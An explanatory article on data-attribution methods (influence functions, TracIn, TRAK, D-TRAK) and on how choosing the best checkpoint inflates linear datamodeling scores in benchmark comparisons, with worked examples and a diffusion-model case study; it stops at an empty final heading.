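# Checkpoint Choice and Run-to-Run Variation in Data-Attribution Benchmarks

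## Attribution scores, checkpoints and the tests that compare methods

Training data attribution, or data attribution, estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. People use it to find mislabelled data, select training data and work out compensation for copyright holders. For each query, an attribution method assigns every training example a number called an attribution score. The query is the test input or generated output that someone wants to trace to the training data.

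Data-attribution methods often rank the same training data differently, so researchers compare them on benchmarks, which measure how well each method does on a test. Most methods compute their attribution scores from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model. Those scores change if the checkpoint comes from earlier in training or from another training run that differed only in its random choices. The same method can therefore get different benchmark results.

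### One query and four documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark in which they knew the right answers in advance. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on made-up facts that it could have learned only from their documents. Some of these facts concern invented functions, such as a function f2 that returns v2 for every input. The query is the prompt "The output of f2(67) is", which the model should complete with v2. None of the documents that teach the fact uses that wording.

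Suppose the training set held just four documents, invented here in the style of the benchmark:

- A states in a sentence that f2 always returns v2.
- B shows f2 returning v2 in a few lines of code.
- C mentions the same fact in a conversation between two engineers.
- D reads "The output of q1(67) is" and goes on to give the value of an unrelated function.

A good method gives A, B and C higher scores for this query than D, which resembles the query but is irrelevant to f2. Yu and colleagues take the documents known to teach a fact and measure recall, the share of them that a method ranks at the top.

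### Checkpoints, runs and seeds

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an example. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, often at the end of an epoch, which is one pass through the training data. A training run is one complete training of a model. Each run has a random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator and so determines the initial parameters, the order of the data and other random choices.

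Two training runs on the same data with different seeds end with different parameters. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, trace the randomness to initialisation, batch sampling, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They warn that it can add enough noise to influence scores to obscure the signal. To account for this, Yu and colleagues trained three models on each version of their dataset, one per seed.

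### Where the parameters enter the scores

The best-known methods use gradients. The gradient of the loss on a document, written ∇L, lists how fast that loss changes with each parameter. If the gradients for document A and the query point in the same direction, a training step on A also lowers the loss on the query. In the formulas below, z is a training example and q is the query.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to deep learning. They wanted to know how the loss on a query would change if someone left out z and trained the model again, without having to do the training. Their derivation gives z a little extra weight in the training loss and works out how the best parameters, θ̂, move in response. They move by −H⁻¹∇L(z; θ̂) per unit of extra weight. Leaving out one of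 n examples is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, and the chain rule carries the movement over to the loss on the query. Apart from the factor 1/n, the score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse accounts for how the other training examples limit the change in the parameters when z is removed. A positive score means z helped, because the loss on the query would rise without it.

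The parameters enter this formula three times, through both gradients and through H. In theory nobody has to choose them, because the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and assumes that training has reached that point. Neural networks meet neither condition, so Koh and Liang applied the formula at the parameters where training had stopped, and found that it still gave useful results on small networks. Since then, θ̂ has in practice meant a checkpoint that researchers have to choose. They also need to state the target quantity, meaning what the scores are meant to estimate, because later work covered in the survey by Deng and colleagues found that in deep networks the formula tracks something other than the effect of leaving out an example and retraining. For large networks H is too big to invert, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which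 treats the network layer by layer.

TracIn uses several checkpoints by design. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, started from an ideal that is easy to state: add up every drop in the loss on q that occurred at a training step on z. One such step moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, or step size, and so lowers the loss on q by about η∇L(z)·∇L(q). Following every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version sums over k saved checkpoints:

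TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z; θᵢ) · ∇L(q; θᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Here, the user must choose which checkpoints to include and how many. Garima and colleagues found early evidence that this choice matters. They gave wrong labels to 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and used TracIn to find the mislabelled images. The top tenth of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs when they used the checkpoint from epoch 30, and more mislabelled trucks when they used the one from epoch 150. They think this happened because the network learns different classes at different times. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step version of TracIn than the last checkpoint did. They advise sampling checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily and avoiding the unstable start of training. They expect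 checkpoints after convergence to add little, because the gradients there are tiny. They also caution that using only the final model may give noisy results. Other researchers still use that variant, called Grad-Dot, because it takes little compute.

The third family takes its name from TRAK, the method that Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. They replace the network near its trained parameters with a linear approximation, which turns the problem into logistic regression. Statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. With M trained models, numbered m = 1 to M, the score before a final clean-up step is

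TRAK(z, q) = [mean over m of (1 − pₘ(z))] × [mean over m of φₘ(q)ᵀ (ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹ φₘ(z)]

In this formula, pₘ(z) is the probability that model m gives to the correct answer on z. The model's output is the log-odds of that answer, log(p/(1 − p)). The vector φₘ(z) is the gradient of the output on z, multiplied by a random matrix that shrinks it from millions of entries to thousands, and Φₘ stacks these vectors for all training examples. Every term depends on the parameters of a trained model. Park and colleagues average over models because the training data cannot, by definition, explain differences between seeds. They train each model on its own random subset of the data, but also allow several checkpoints of one run as a substitute that takes less compute.

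### Methods with no checkpoint to choose

Some methods don't use the model under study. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, sort twelve methods by the information they use: gradients, the internal states of the model, embeddings from an outside model, or overlap in wording. BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, belongs to the last group. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. An outside embedding model turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors. Both need only the texts, so their scores for documents A to D are the same at every checkpoint and for every seed. A method that compares the internal states of the model under study is also a similarity method, but it requires choosing a checkpoint.

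Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between methods that draw on different kinds of information, so which kind performs best depends heavily on the test. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, BM25 did well throughout because a rare name such as f2 matches the query to the right documents. TRAK's recall on the same task fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, corrupted the labels consistently so that shared wording no longer revealed the source, and there the attribution methods beat BM25. Stable scores make methods easier to compare, but they can still be consistently wrong.

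### The linear datamodeling score

Nobody knows the true sources of most models' outputs, so researchers use retraining as the reference. Their standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined as follows.

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, typically half of the full set.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the query. Because seeds matter, train several models per subset and average their outputs.
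3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and again by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation).
5. Repeat for many queries and take the mean.

A method might give the same four documents the scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0. The last two columns show made-up outputs of retrained models, given as the log-odds of the answer v2.

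| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | −0.3 | 4 |

Two subsets are each off by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 2. For four subsets, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

If the scores are computed from another checkpoint, B and C might swap values, so that B = 1 and C = 2. The sums become 5, 6, 3 and 2, the ranking is perfect and the LDS rises to 1. If we instead keep the original scores and retrain on A and B with a new seed, the output might be 2.7 instead of 2.1. The original checkpoint then has an LDS of 1, and the other checkpoint drops to 0.8. The attribution method is the same in all four calculations. With hundreds of subsets and queries, a single swap affects the LDS much less, but the choice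 of checkpoint and the retraining seed can still change it in the same ways.

Two more tests rely on retraining. In leave-one-out retraining, researchers delete one example, retrain and compare the change in the output with the change the method predicted. In a removal test, they delete the examples the method ranks highest, retrain and check whether the output changes.

### Where chance and choice enter

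An LDS result depends on at least five things besides the method:

- **The checkpoint attributed.** The researcher picks it, and often simply takes the last one.
- **The run it belongs to.** A second run with a new seed would have produced another checkpoint at the same epoch.
- **The method's own sampling.** TRAK draws a random projection matrix. EK-FAC, as researchers commonly run it, estimates curvature from labels that it samples from the model's predictions.
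- **The seeds of the retrained models.** They shift the outputs that serve as the reference.
- **The subsets and queries drawn.** Another draw gives another correlation.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) sorts the errors in a similar way, into three kinds that more computing can reduce. Attribution noise is variation in a method's scores, from the model run or from sampling. Researchers reduce it with an attribution ensemble, which averages the scores from several independent computations of the same method. Retraining noise is variation in the outputs of models trained on the same subset with different seeds, and researchers reduce it by training models with more seeds on each subset. The third error comes from the limited number of subsets, and researchers reduce it by drawing more of them.

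Using many queries helps less than it may seem to. Vary and colleagues point out that one retrained model supplies the outputs for all queries, so its random errors are correlated across them, and two thousand queries don't amount to two thousand independent measurements. Published error bars can also mislead. Park and colleagues compute their 95% confidence intervals by resampling the subsets. These intervals show how much the LDS might change with other subsets, but not how much it might change if the attributed models came from other seeds or epochs.

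### Why tuning is expensive

A researcher who tunes an ordinary model tries several settings and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data, which takes little more than running each candidate on that data. For attribution the corresponding check is an LDS evaluation, and that needs retrained models:

| Source | Setting | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 100 subsets, 5 seeds each | 500 |
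| *Bergson* (2026), an attribution software library | GPT-2, 50 queries | 400 |
| Vary and colleagues | Image classifier, 300 subsets, 40 seeds each | 12,000 |
| Vary and colleagues | GPT-2, 400 subsets, 20 seeds each | 8,000 |

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran smaller evaluations in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, with 50 retrained models per experiment. They still consider a conventional search over settings by LDS or leave-one-out retraining computationally impractical, and they count the training epoch of the attributed checkpoint among those settings. Leave-one-out retraining requires no less computation. In *dattri*, a software library and benchmark, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5,000 models for each of two small classifiers of handwritten digits.

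Almost all the computation goes into retraining the models, which do not depend on the method under test. Once these models exist, testing another checkpoint against them takes only one more attribution computation. The *dattri* library provides 100 half-data models for each benchmark setting, 50 for computing attribution scores and 50 for the LDS. Park and colleagues already use such models in TRAK's final step, which sets small scores to zero, to choose the cut-off by cross-validation for the highest LDS. On an established benchmark, a researcher can therefore try ten checkpoints with modest extra computation and see which does best. Someone who wants to attribute the outputs of a new model usually has no retrained models and has to choose a checkpoint without that test.

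## Why the best of several checkpoints scores too high

Suppose a researcher tests a method at ten checkpoints of one training run and reports only the highest LDS, a practice called best-checkpoint reporting. On average, her score will be higher than the one she would get at the same epoch of a new run, because luck partly determined which checkpoint scored highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where anyone who picks the option with the highest uncertain estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

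### The parts of a benchmark score

Write a method's benchmark score at checkpoint k as

score_k = μ + t_k + e_k

Here μ is the method's mean over checkpoints and training runs. The trend t_k is how much better or worse the method does at checkpoint k in every run. For example, a method may always do better at epoch 10 than at epoch 50. The random fluctuation e_k averages zero over repetitions and has standard deviation s. It includes attribution noise and the random choice of subsets, queries and retraining seeds in the test.

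The trend is useful because a researcher who learns that a method works best halfway through training can apply that to the next model. A lucky fluctuation at epoch 30 of one run doesn't help predict the score at epoch 30 of the next. A researcher who takes the maximum can't tell the trend from the fluctuation, so she tends to pick a checkpoint where both are high. Selection inflation, the part of her result that comes from luck, is the average difference between the score she reports and the score the chosen checkpoint would get on a fresh run.

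### The expected maximum of K scores

Take the simplest case first, in which the trend is flat and the K fluctuations are independent and normally distributed. The highest of K values lies below x only if all of them do. For standard normal values that has probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single value lies below x. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and the mean of that density is

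c_K = ∫ x · K φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve. The expected best score is therefore μ + c_K · s. The multiplier c_K is 1.16 for five checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. It grows slowly, so the spread s usually matters more than a few extra tries.

Two methods, A and B, both have a mean LDS of 0.30, but B's scores vary more (s = 0.04) than A's (s = 0.01). A third method, C, has no checkpoint to choose (BM25 is an example) and scores 0.32, so on average it is the best by 0.02.

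If the researcher reports A and B at the best of ten checkpoints, she can expect about 0.315 for A and 0.362 for B. C, at 0.32, now scores 0.042 lower than B. B's best exceeds A's best in about 98% of repetitions and exceeds C's score in about 97%.

Real fluctuations need not be normal. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares the normal case with the worst case. For ten independent fluctuations with the same distribution, the multiplier can be as high as 2.06. So 1.54 is a reasonable guess for B, but a very lopsided distribution could inflate B's result further.

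### Checkpoints of one run are correlated

Assuming that the scores are independent overestimates how much choosing the best checkpoint inflates the result. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters, and the researcher tests all of them against the same retrained models. If those models happen to suit the method, all ten scores rise together.

Suppose every pair of checkpoints has the same correlation r. Each fluctuation then splits into a shared part u and a part v_k of its own, all independent with variance 1:

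e_k = s · (√r · u + √(1−r) · v_k)

The shared part moves all ten scores by the same amount, so it has no effect on which checkpoint wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the separate parts compete. The expected best score becomes

μ + c_K · s · √(1−r)

With r = 0.75 the square root is 0.5, which halves the inflation. The table gives the expected best score for both methods.

| Checkpoints tried | c_K | A, independent | B, independent | A, r = 0.75 | B, r = 0.75 |
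|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.312 | 0.347 | 0.306 | 0.323 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.315 | 0.362 | 0.308 | 0.331 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.319 | 0.375 | 0.309 | 0.337 |

C's score of 0.32 is still lower than B's best in every row except the first. With ten checkpoints, C would score higher on average only if r exceeded about 0.89. The factor √(1−r) doesn't require a normal distribution. With equal variances and equal correlations, the general bound of Viakhirev and colleagues is (K−1)/√K · s · √(1−r) for any distribution.

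Measurements elsewhere in machine learning suggest that correlation can greatly reduce the inflation. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) logged every candidate that their program Orcetra tried while searching for a good model for a dataset. Orcetra scored all candidates on the test set and reported the highest score. The resulting bias reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of what the usual bound for independent noise, σ√(2 ln K), predicts. Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference to the test rows that all candidates shared. Some of the difference must also come from the bound, which is looser than c_K · s.

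*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, found that stopping training according to the test-set loss, which amounts to choosing a checkpoint on the test set, raised the average AUC by 0.008. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In a separate experiment, the bias from picking the best of several algorithms did not grow detectably as the number of candidates rose from one to eleven, because the algorithms made such similar errors.

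These results are a reason not to assume that every best-checkpoint score is badly inflated, but they don't show how large the inflation is in data attribution. There, the shared retrained models correspond to the shared test rows, but each checkpoint also has its own gradients and often its own random projection. Two methods can therefore differ in r as well as in s, and a researcher has to measure both.

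### Choosing on one run and reporting on another

A second training run removes most of the inflation. The researcher picks the best epoch, k*, using the first run. She then trains again with a new seed, computes the attribution scores at epoch k* of the new run and reports that result:

score′_k* = μ + t_k* + e′_k*

The new fluctuation e′ did not affect which epoch was chosen as k*, so it averages zero there, as at every other epoch. The trend carries over because it is defined as the part that repeats. In the example with the flat trend, A and B both return to 0.30 and C is ahead again.

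When one epoch really is better than another, the higher score reflects both a real gain and selection inflation. Suppose B has an expected LDS of 0.35 at epoch 10 and 0.30 at epoch 50, with independent fluctuations of s = 0.04. A researcher who compares the two epochs on one run picks epoch 10 about 81% of the time. The higher of her two scores averages 0.356, but a new run averages 0.341 at the epoch she picked. The difference of 0.015 is selection inflation. The new-run average is still 0.041 above the expected LDS at epoch 50, and she can expect that gain to repeat.

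The steeper the trend, the smaller the inflation, because luck then decides fewer of the choices:

| Expected LDS at epoch 10 | Expected LDS at epoch 50 | Selection inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.005 |

The figure of 0.341 is a fair estimate of what someone gets by choosing the epoch from a single run. It is slightly below the 0.35 that epoch 10, the true best epoch, would give, because the researcher picks the wrong epoch 19% of the time.

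The new run may still score too high if the researcher tests it against the same retrained models as the first run, because an epoch that happened to fit the random errors of those models may fit them again. She can avoid this by choosing the epoch with half of the subsets and their retrained models and reporting the score on the other half. Splitting only the queries would help less, because their errors are correlated.

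Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the gain from choosing the best checkpoint remains under such a split. They used 75 fine-tuning runs of language models, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. In each run they took the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on half of the test questions and compared it with the final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate on the questions used to choose it, but only 0.05 points more accurate on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). Almost the entire gain was selection inflation, even though the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points.

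This is close to the problem in attribution benchmarks, with two differences. Chang and colleagues measured model accuracy, which may have a flatter trend late in fine-tuning than an attribution method's score. They also split the questions within each run, so any luck specific to a run affected both halves.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) already chooses checkpoints this way. It splits 100 prompts in half 200 times, each time picking the checkpoint with the highest hit rate on one half and measuring that checkpoint's hit rate on the other. It reports the checkpoint that wins the most splits, except in one setting, where it reports step 25 although step 125 won 156 of the 200 splits.

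### Whose best checkpoint goes into the table

The effect on a comparison depends on which methods the researcher reports at their best.

If she does this only for the baselines (the older methods in the comparison), she puts the new method at a disadvantage. Suppose C is the new method. The table lists 0.320 for C and 0.362 for B, so readers conclude that C is worse than B.

If a researcher reports the best of several checkpoints only for her new method, she gives it an unfair advantage over the baselines. With B as the new method and A as a baseline at a checkpoint fixed in advance, the table shows 0.362 for B and 0.300 for A, although the two are equally good. Zhang and Zhao document a similar case in their own work on Orcetra, which was selected on the test set. It seemed to win on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, which made their choices on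 the training data and used the test set once. Zhang and Zhao then reran part of the comparison with a separate validation set and strictly equal computing time, and Orcetra's share of wins on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selection on the test set accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the fall, and most of the rest came from the extra computing time Orcetra had used.

Reporting each method's best checkpoint favours unstable methods, despite looking even-handed. The ranking becomes B, C, A, even though C has the highest average.

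Reporting the best checkpoint also favours methods tested at more checkpoints. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores fluctuate independently with the same spread. If one is tested at K₁ checkpoints and the other at K₂, each of the K₁ + K₂ scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the first method wins with probability K₁/(K₁ + K₂). A method tested at ten checkpoints wins 67% of the time against one tested at five, and 91% of the time against one tested at a single checkpoint. A method that doesn't use checkpoints gets only one try, and is therefore at a disadvantage, unless it has other settings to tune.

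Methods can get unequal numbers of tries even when the checkpoint is fixed. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) computes the baselines only at the final checkpoint, but for every method except TracIn it tries five strengths of regularisation, a term that keeps the matrix inverse stable. The exception is reasonable, because TracIn inverts no matrix and so has no such setting. But if the results table reports the best of the five, the other methods still get five chances at a high score while TracIn gets one.

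Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, offer the best evidence that reporting every method at its best may do little harm. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets, with eight architectures per dataset and 30 random settings per search. For each search, they picked the best setting once on validation data and once on test data. Picking on test data raised the scores significantly on all five datasets but barely changed the ranking of the architectures, as long as they were all tuned that way. The researchers still call it unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data.

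Their argument assumes that the real differences between models are larger than the accidental ones. That assumption fails in the example above, where the real difference is 0.02 and B's fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.04. Their experiment also gave every architecture the same 30 tries, but attribution benchmarks often compare methods with one checkpoint, several or none, and the methods can differ in stability.

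### The case for showing baselines at their best

Researchers who introduce a method sometimes deliberately choose the best checkpoint for each baseline, to rule out the objection that they tested the older methods under poor conditions. This makes a win more convincing. A baseline's expected best score is at least as high as its mean, so a new method that still beats it has probably beaten it by more than the reported margin. Suppose a new method D has an expected score of 0.38 at a checkpoint fixed in advance. It leads B's best by about 0.018, but its real lead over B's average is 0.08.

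The defence holds only if the researcher fixed D's checkpoint and other settings without looking at the benchmark. If she tried twenty variants of D and kept the best, D's score is inflated too, perhaps by more than the baselines' scores. A single win could also be luck if D's score varies between runs.

A loss is much weaker evidence. C loses to B's best score by 0.042 even though C is better on average. A method that really is worse than B would also lose, so a reader who sees only the highest scores can't tell the two cases apart.

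The size of a gap is just as hard to interpret. D leads A's best score by 0.065 and B's best by 0.018, which makes B look like a much stronger baseline than A, even though A and B have the same mean. A table like this can therefore support the claim that D beats both baselines, but not a ranking of the baselines or a claim about how much D improves on them.

It is also fair to give a baseline a favourable epoch if the method reliably works better in the middle of training, because testing it at the end would understate its performance. This argument justifies allowing for the trend, which the researcher can do by choosing the baseline's epoch on a separate run.

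### Users cannot search for the best checkpoint

Someone attributing the outputs of a new model usually has no retrained models with which to find the best of ten checkpoints, so they could get the best-checkpoint result only by chance.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found that the final checkpoint of their image generators was not the best one for TRAK, but still used it by default for all methods. They argue that finding the best checkpoint would take many attribution computations, and that in practice people may have access only to the final model.

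*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions about language models whose prompts have been tuned on a benchmark. The first is which candidate looked best on the sample at hand. The second is how well the whole procedure, including tuning, would do on new data. For data attribution, answering the second question requires a rule that chooses a checkpoint without using the benchmark, and the relevant score is the one obtained with that rule.

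The simplest such rule is to take the final checkpoint. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024), like Garima and colleagues, recommends using checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, which anyone can see in the training log. It also warns that single examples can have unusually large gradients at particular checkpoints and then dominate the scores for many queries. Vary and colleagues choose the checkpoints for each method in advance. They compute EK-FAC at the final checkpoint, and for TracIn on CIFAR-10 they combine six checkpoints saved every four epochs. They then average the attribution scores over training runs so that no single lucky checkpoint decides the result.

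A user could also copy the best epoch from a published benchmark. That works only if the trend across epochs is the same for the new model and data, but Wang and colleagues found that an epoch that was best in one setting did poorly in another.

### Precedents in machine learning

The same problem arises when machine-learning researchers compare models after different amounts of tuning. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score as a function of n, the number of settings tried. Their calculation is similar to the one for c_K, but uses the observed scores instead of the normal distribution. If a share P(v) of all observed scores is at most v, the best of n random tries is at most v with probability P(v)^n.

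They applied this to two text classifiers, with 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten tries, but a convolutional neural network overtook it with more. A table with only the best score for each model would not have shown that the winner depends on the number of tries.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula in effect draws from the observed scores with replacement. The same mediocre score can therefore come up twice and take the place of a better one. They derived an unbiased version.

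Neither version applies directly to checkpoints, because both assume independent random draws, and the checkpoints of one run follow each other in a fixed order. Both also describe the best score on the data used to make the choice, so they show the number of tries but don't remove the inflation. The practice of stating how many settings one tried still applies to checkpoints.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that rates language models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4.

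To see how much ratings vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a company free to choose would have published the higher rating. In a simulation, a weaker family of models with several private attempts overtook a stronger family that had only one. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the advantage gained from testing several versions, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every result permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

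No published study appears to have measured selection inflation in a data-attribution benchmark. Wang and colleagues come closest by recording how the LDS changes with the training epoch. A researcher would need benchmark scores at the same epochs of several training runs to measure the inflation, because the curve from one run combines the trend across epochs with the fluctuation around it. On an established benchmark, that would take only a few more training runs and computing attributions for their checkpoints.

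## Diffusion models: TRAK's gap to D-TRAK depends on the checkpoint

When comparing attribution methods for image generators, Zheng and colleagues plotted the LDS of TRAK and their own D-TRAK over training and found that the two scores peak at different epochs. They explained why they still compared the methods at the end of training.

The generators are diffusion models, which learn to predict the random noise in a noisy image. They generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Each noise level has a number called a timestep, here from 1 (almost no noise) to 1,000 (almost pure noise).

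### How D-TRAK changes the gradient

TRAK uses the gradient of the model's output on an image, and for a diffusion model the obvious output is the training loss. If ε is the noise in the image and ε_θ is the noise that the model predicts, this loss is the average of ‖ε_θ − ε‖² over timesteps and random draws of ε. D-TRAK uses the average of ‖ε_θ‖² instead, which depends on how large the prediction is and not on whether it is right. At one timestep, the gradients are

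TRAK: 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ ∇ε_θ

D-TRAK: 2 ε_θᵀ ∇ε_θ

TRAK and D-TRAK both use ∇ε_θ, the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to its parameters. TRAK weights this gradient by the model's error, while D-TRAK weights it by the prediction itself. The remaining steps are the same.

This change has no theoretical justification. The benchmark still measures how well a method predicts the training loss of retrained models, but D-TRAK predicts that loss from the gradient of a different function. Zheng and colleagues found the change by trying six replacements for the loss on a small dataset. Four of them reached an LDS of 29 to 31 on held-out images, while TRAK scored 19.5. (The LDS is a correlation given in per cent, so 29 means 0.29.) They also mixed the two weightings in different proportions, and the mixture that equals TRAK had the lowest LDS. Even weighting ∇ε_θ by only the added noise, without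 the model's prediction, worked better than TRAK. They infer that TRAK's gradient retains less of the information in ∇ε_θ.

TRAK may get worse late in training because the error ε_θ − ε shrinks as the model learns, so TRAK weights ∇ε_θ by the small errors that remain. In contrast, ε_θ stays about as large as the noise. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### The comparison at the final checkpoint

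Zheng and colleagues trained models from scratch on photographs and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on paintings.

| Dataset | Training images | Trained parameters | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (cars and horses) | 5,000 | 35.7 million | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 35.7 million | 200 |
| CelebA (faces) | 5,000 | 118.8 million | 200 |
| ArtBench-2 (two styles of painting) | 5,000 | 25.5 million | 100 |
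| ArtBench-5 (five styles) | 12,500 | 25.5 million | 100 |

For each dataset, they drew 64 random halves of the training data and trained three models with different seeds on each half, 192 models in all. The queries were 1,000 held-out images, which they call validation images, and 1,000 images from the generator. In the main comparison, the attribution scores for each dataset come from a single model trained on all the data. Computing gradients at all 1,000 timesteps would take a lot of computation, so they averaged over 10 or 100 evenly spaced timesteps.

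At the final checkpoint, the LDS was as follows:

| Queries | TRAK, 10 timesteps | D-TRAK, 10 timesteps | TRAK, 100 timesteps | D-TRAK, 100 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, validation | 11.42 | 26.79 | 23.59 | 33.74 |
| CIFAR-2, generated | 5.78 | 18.82 | 15.87 | 25.67 |
| CelebA, validation | 11.28 | 22.83 | 20.02 | 28.69 |
| CelebA, generated | 7.02 | 16.84 | 14.71 | 21.47 |
| ArtBench-2, validation | 12.26 | 27.61 | 27.28 | 32.38 |
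| ArtBench-2, generated | 7.78 | 24.16 | 20.02 | 26.53 |

D-TRAK leads in every row by 5 to 16 points, and even with 10 timesteps it beats TRAK with 100. D-TRAK also did better in a removal test. For each of 60 generated images, the researchers deleted the 1,000 training images that a method ranked highest, retrained the model and generated the image again from the same seed. On CIFAR-2, the median distance between the new and original images was 8.97 after deleting the images ranked highest by D-TRAK and 5.90 after deleting those ranked highest by TRAK.

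### TRAK peaks earlier in training

On CIFAR-2, CelebA and ArtBench-2, Zheng and colleagues also computed the LDS at earlier checkpoints. D-TRAK scored highest at the final checkpoint, which the table uses, but TRAK scored highest at an earlier one. The gap would therefore be smaller if each method used its best checkpoint. With 1,000 timesteps and its best checkpoint, TRAK reached scores comparable to D-TRAK's on ArtBench-2.

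Each curve comes from one training run, so its shape may be due to chance. But the same pattern appeared on three datasets, with a separately trained model for each, so a real trend is a more likely explanation than three lucky early checkpoints.

### Are the reasons for the final checkpoint good ones?

The researchers use the final checkpoint because searching for the best one takes a lot of computation and users don't have access to earlier ones.

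The computation required is a real obstacle for users, but it was a weaker reason not to search over checkpoints in this benchmark, because the retrained models already existed and the researchers had computed attributions at many epochs to draw their curves. They did search over the regularisation strength λ, trying 27 values between 0.01 and 5 million on the benchmark itself and reporting the highest LDS for both TRAK and D-TRAK. Trying another value of λ takes much less computation than trying another checkpoint, because the gradients stay the same. Still, someone attributing a new model usually can't choose λ by LDS either. The published scores therefore use a fixed rule for the checkpoint but the best of 27 values for λ.

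Luck in the λ search probably contributes little to the gap. The search tried the same number of λ values for both methods. All 27 values also share the same gradients and retrained models, so the fluctuations in their scores are highly correlated.

The researchers also cite computation as their reason for setting aside TRAK's good result on ArtBench-2, calling it unrealistic to compute gradients at 1,000 timesteps. But elsewhere in the paper they average the scores of eight models at 100 timesteps each, which requires training eight extra models and computing 800 gradients per image.

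The better argument for using the final checkpoint is that people who download a finished model may have access to nothing else, so they need to know which method works on that model. A developer who trained the model and saved earlier checkpoints could use those too. The comparison also doesn't limit every method to the final model, since TracIn uses four checkpoints, which on CIFAR-2 come from epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200.

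Using the final checkpoint avoids selection inflation from searching over epochs, but it favours a method that peaks there. D-TRAK may have a further advantage, because its designers used LDS to choose which function's gradient to use, with the final checkpoint as their default, and might have chosen another function at epoch 100. Giving each method its best epoch would remove this advantage, but it would favour the less stable method.

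### The error bars leave out the attributed model

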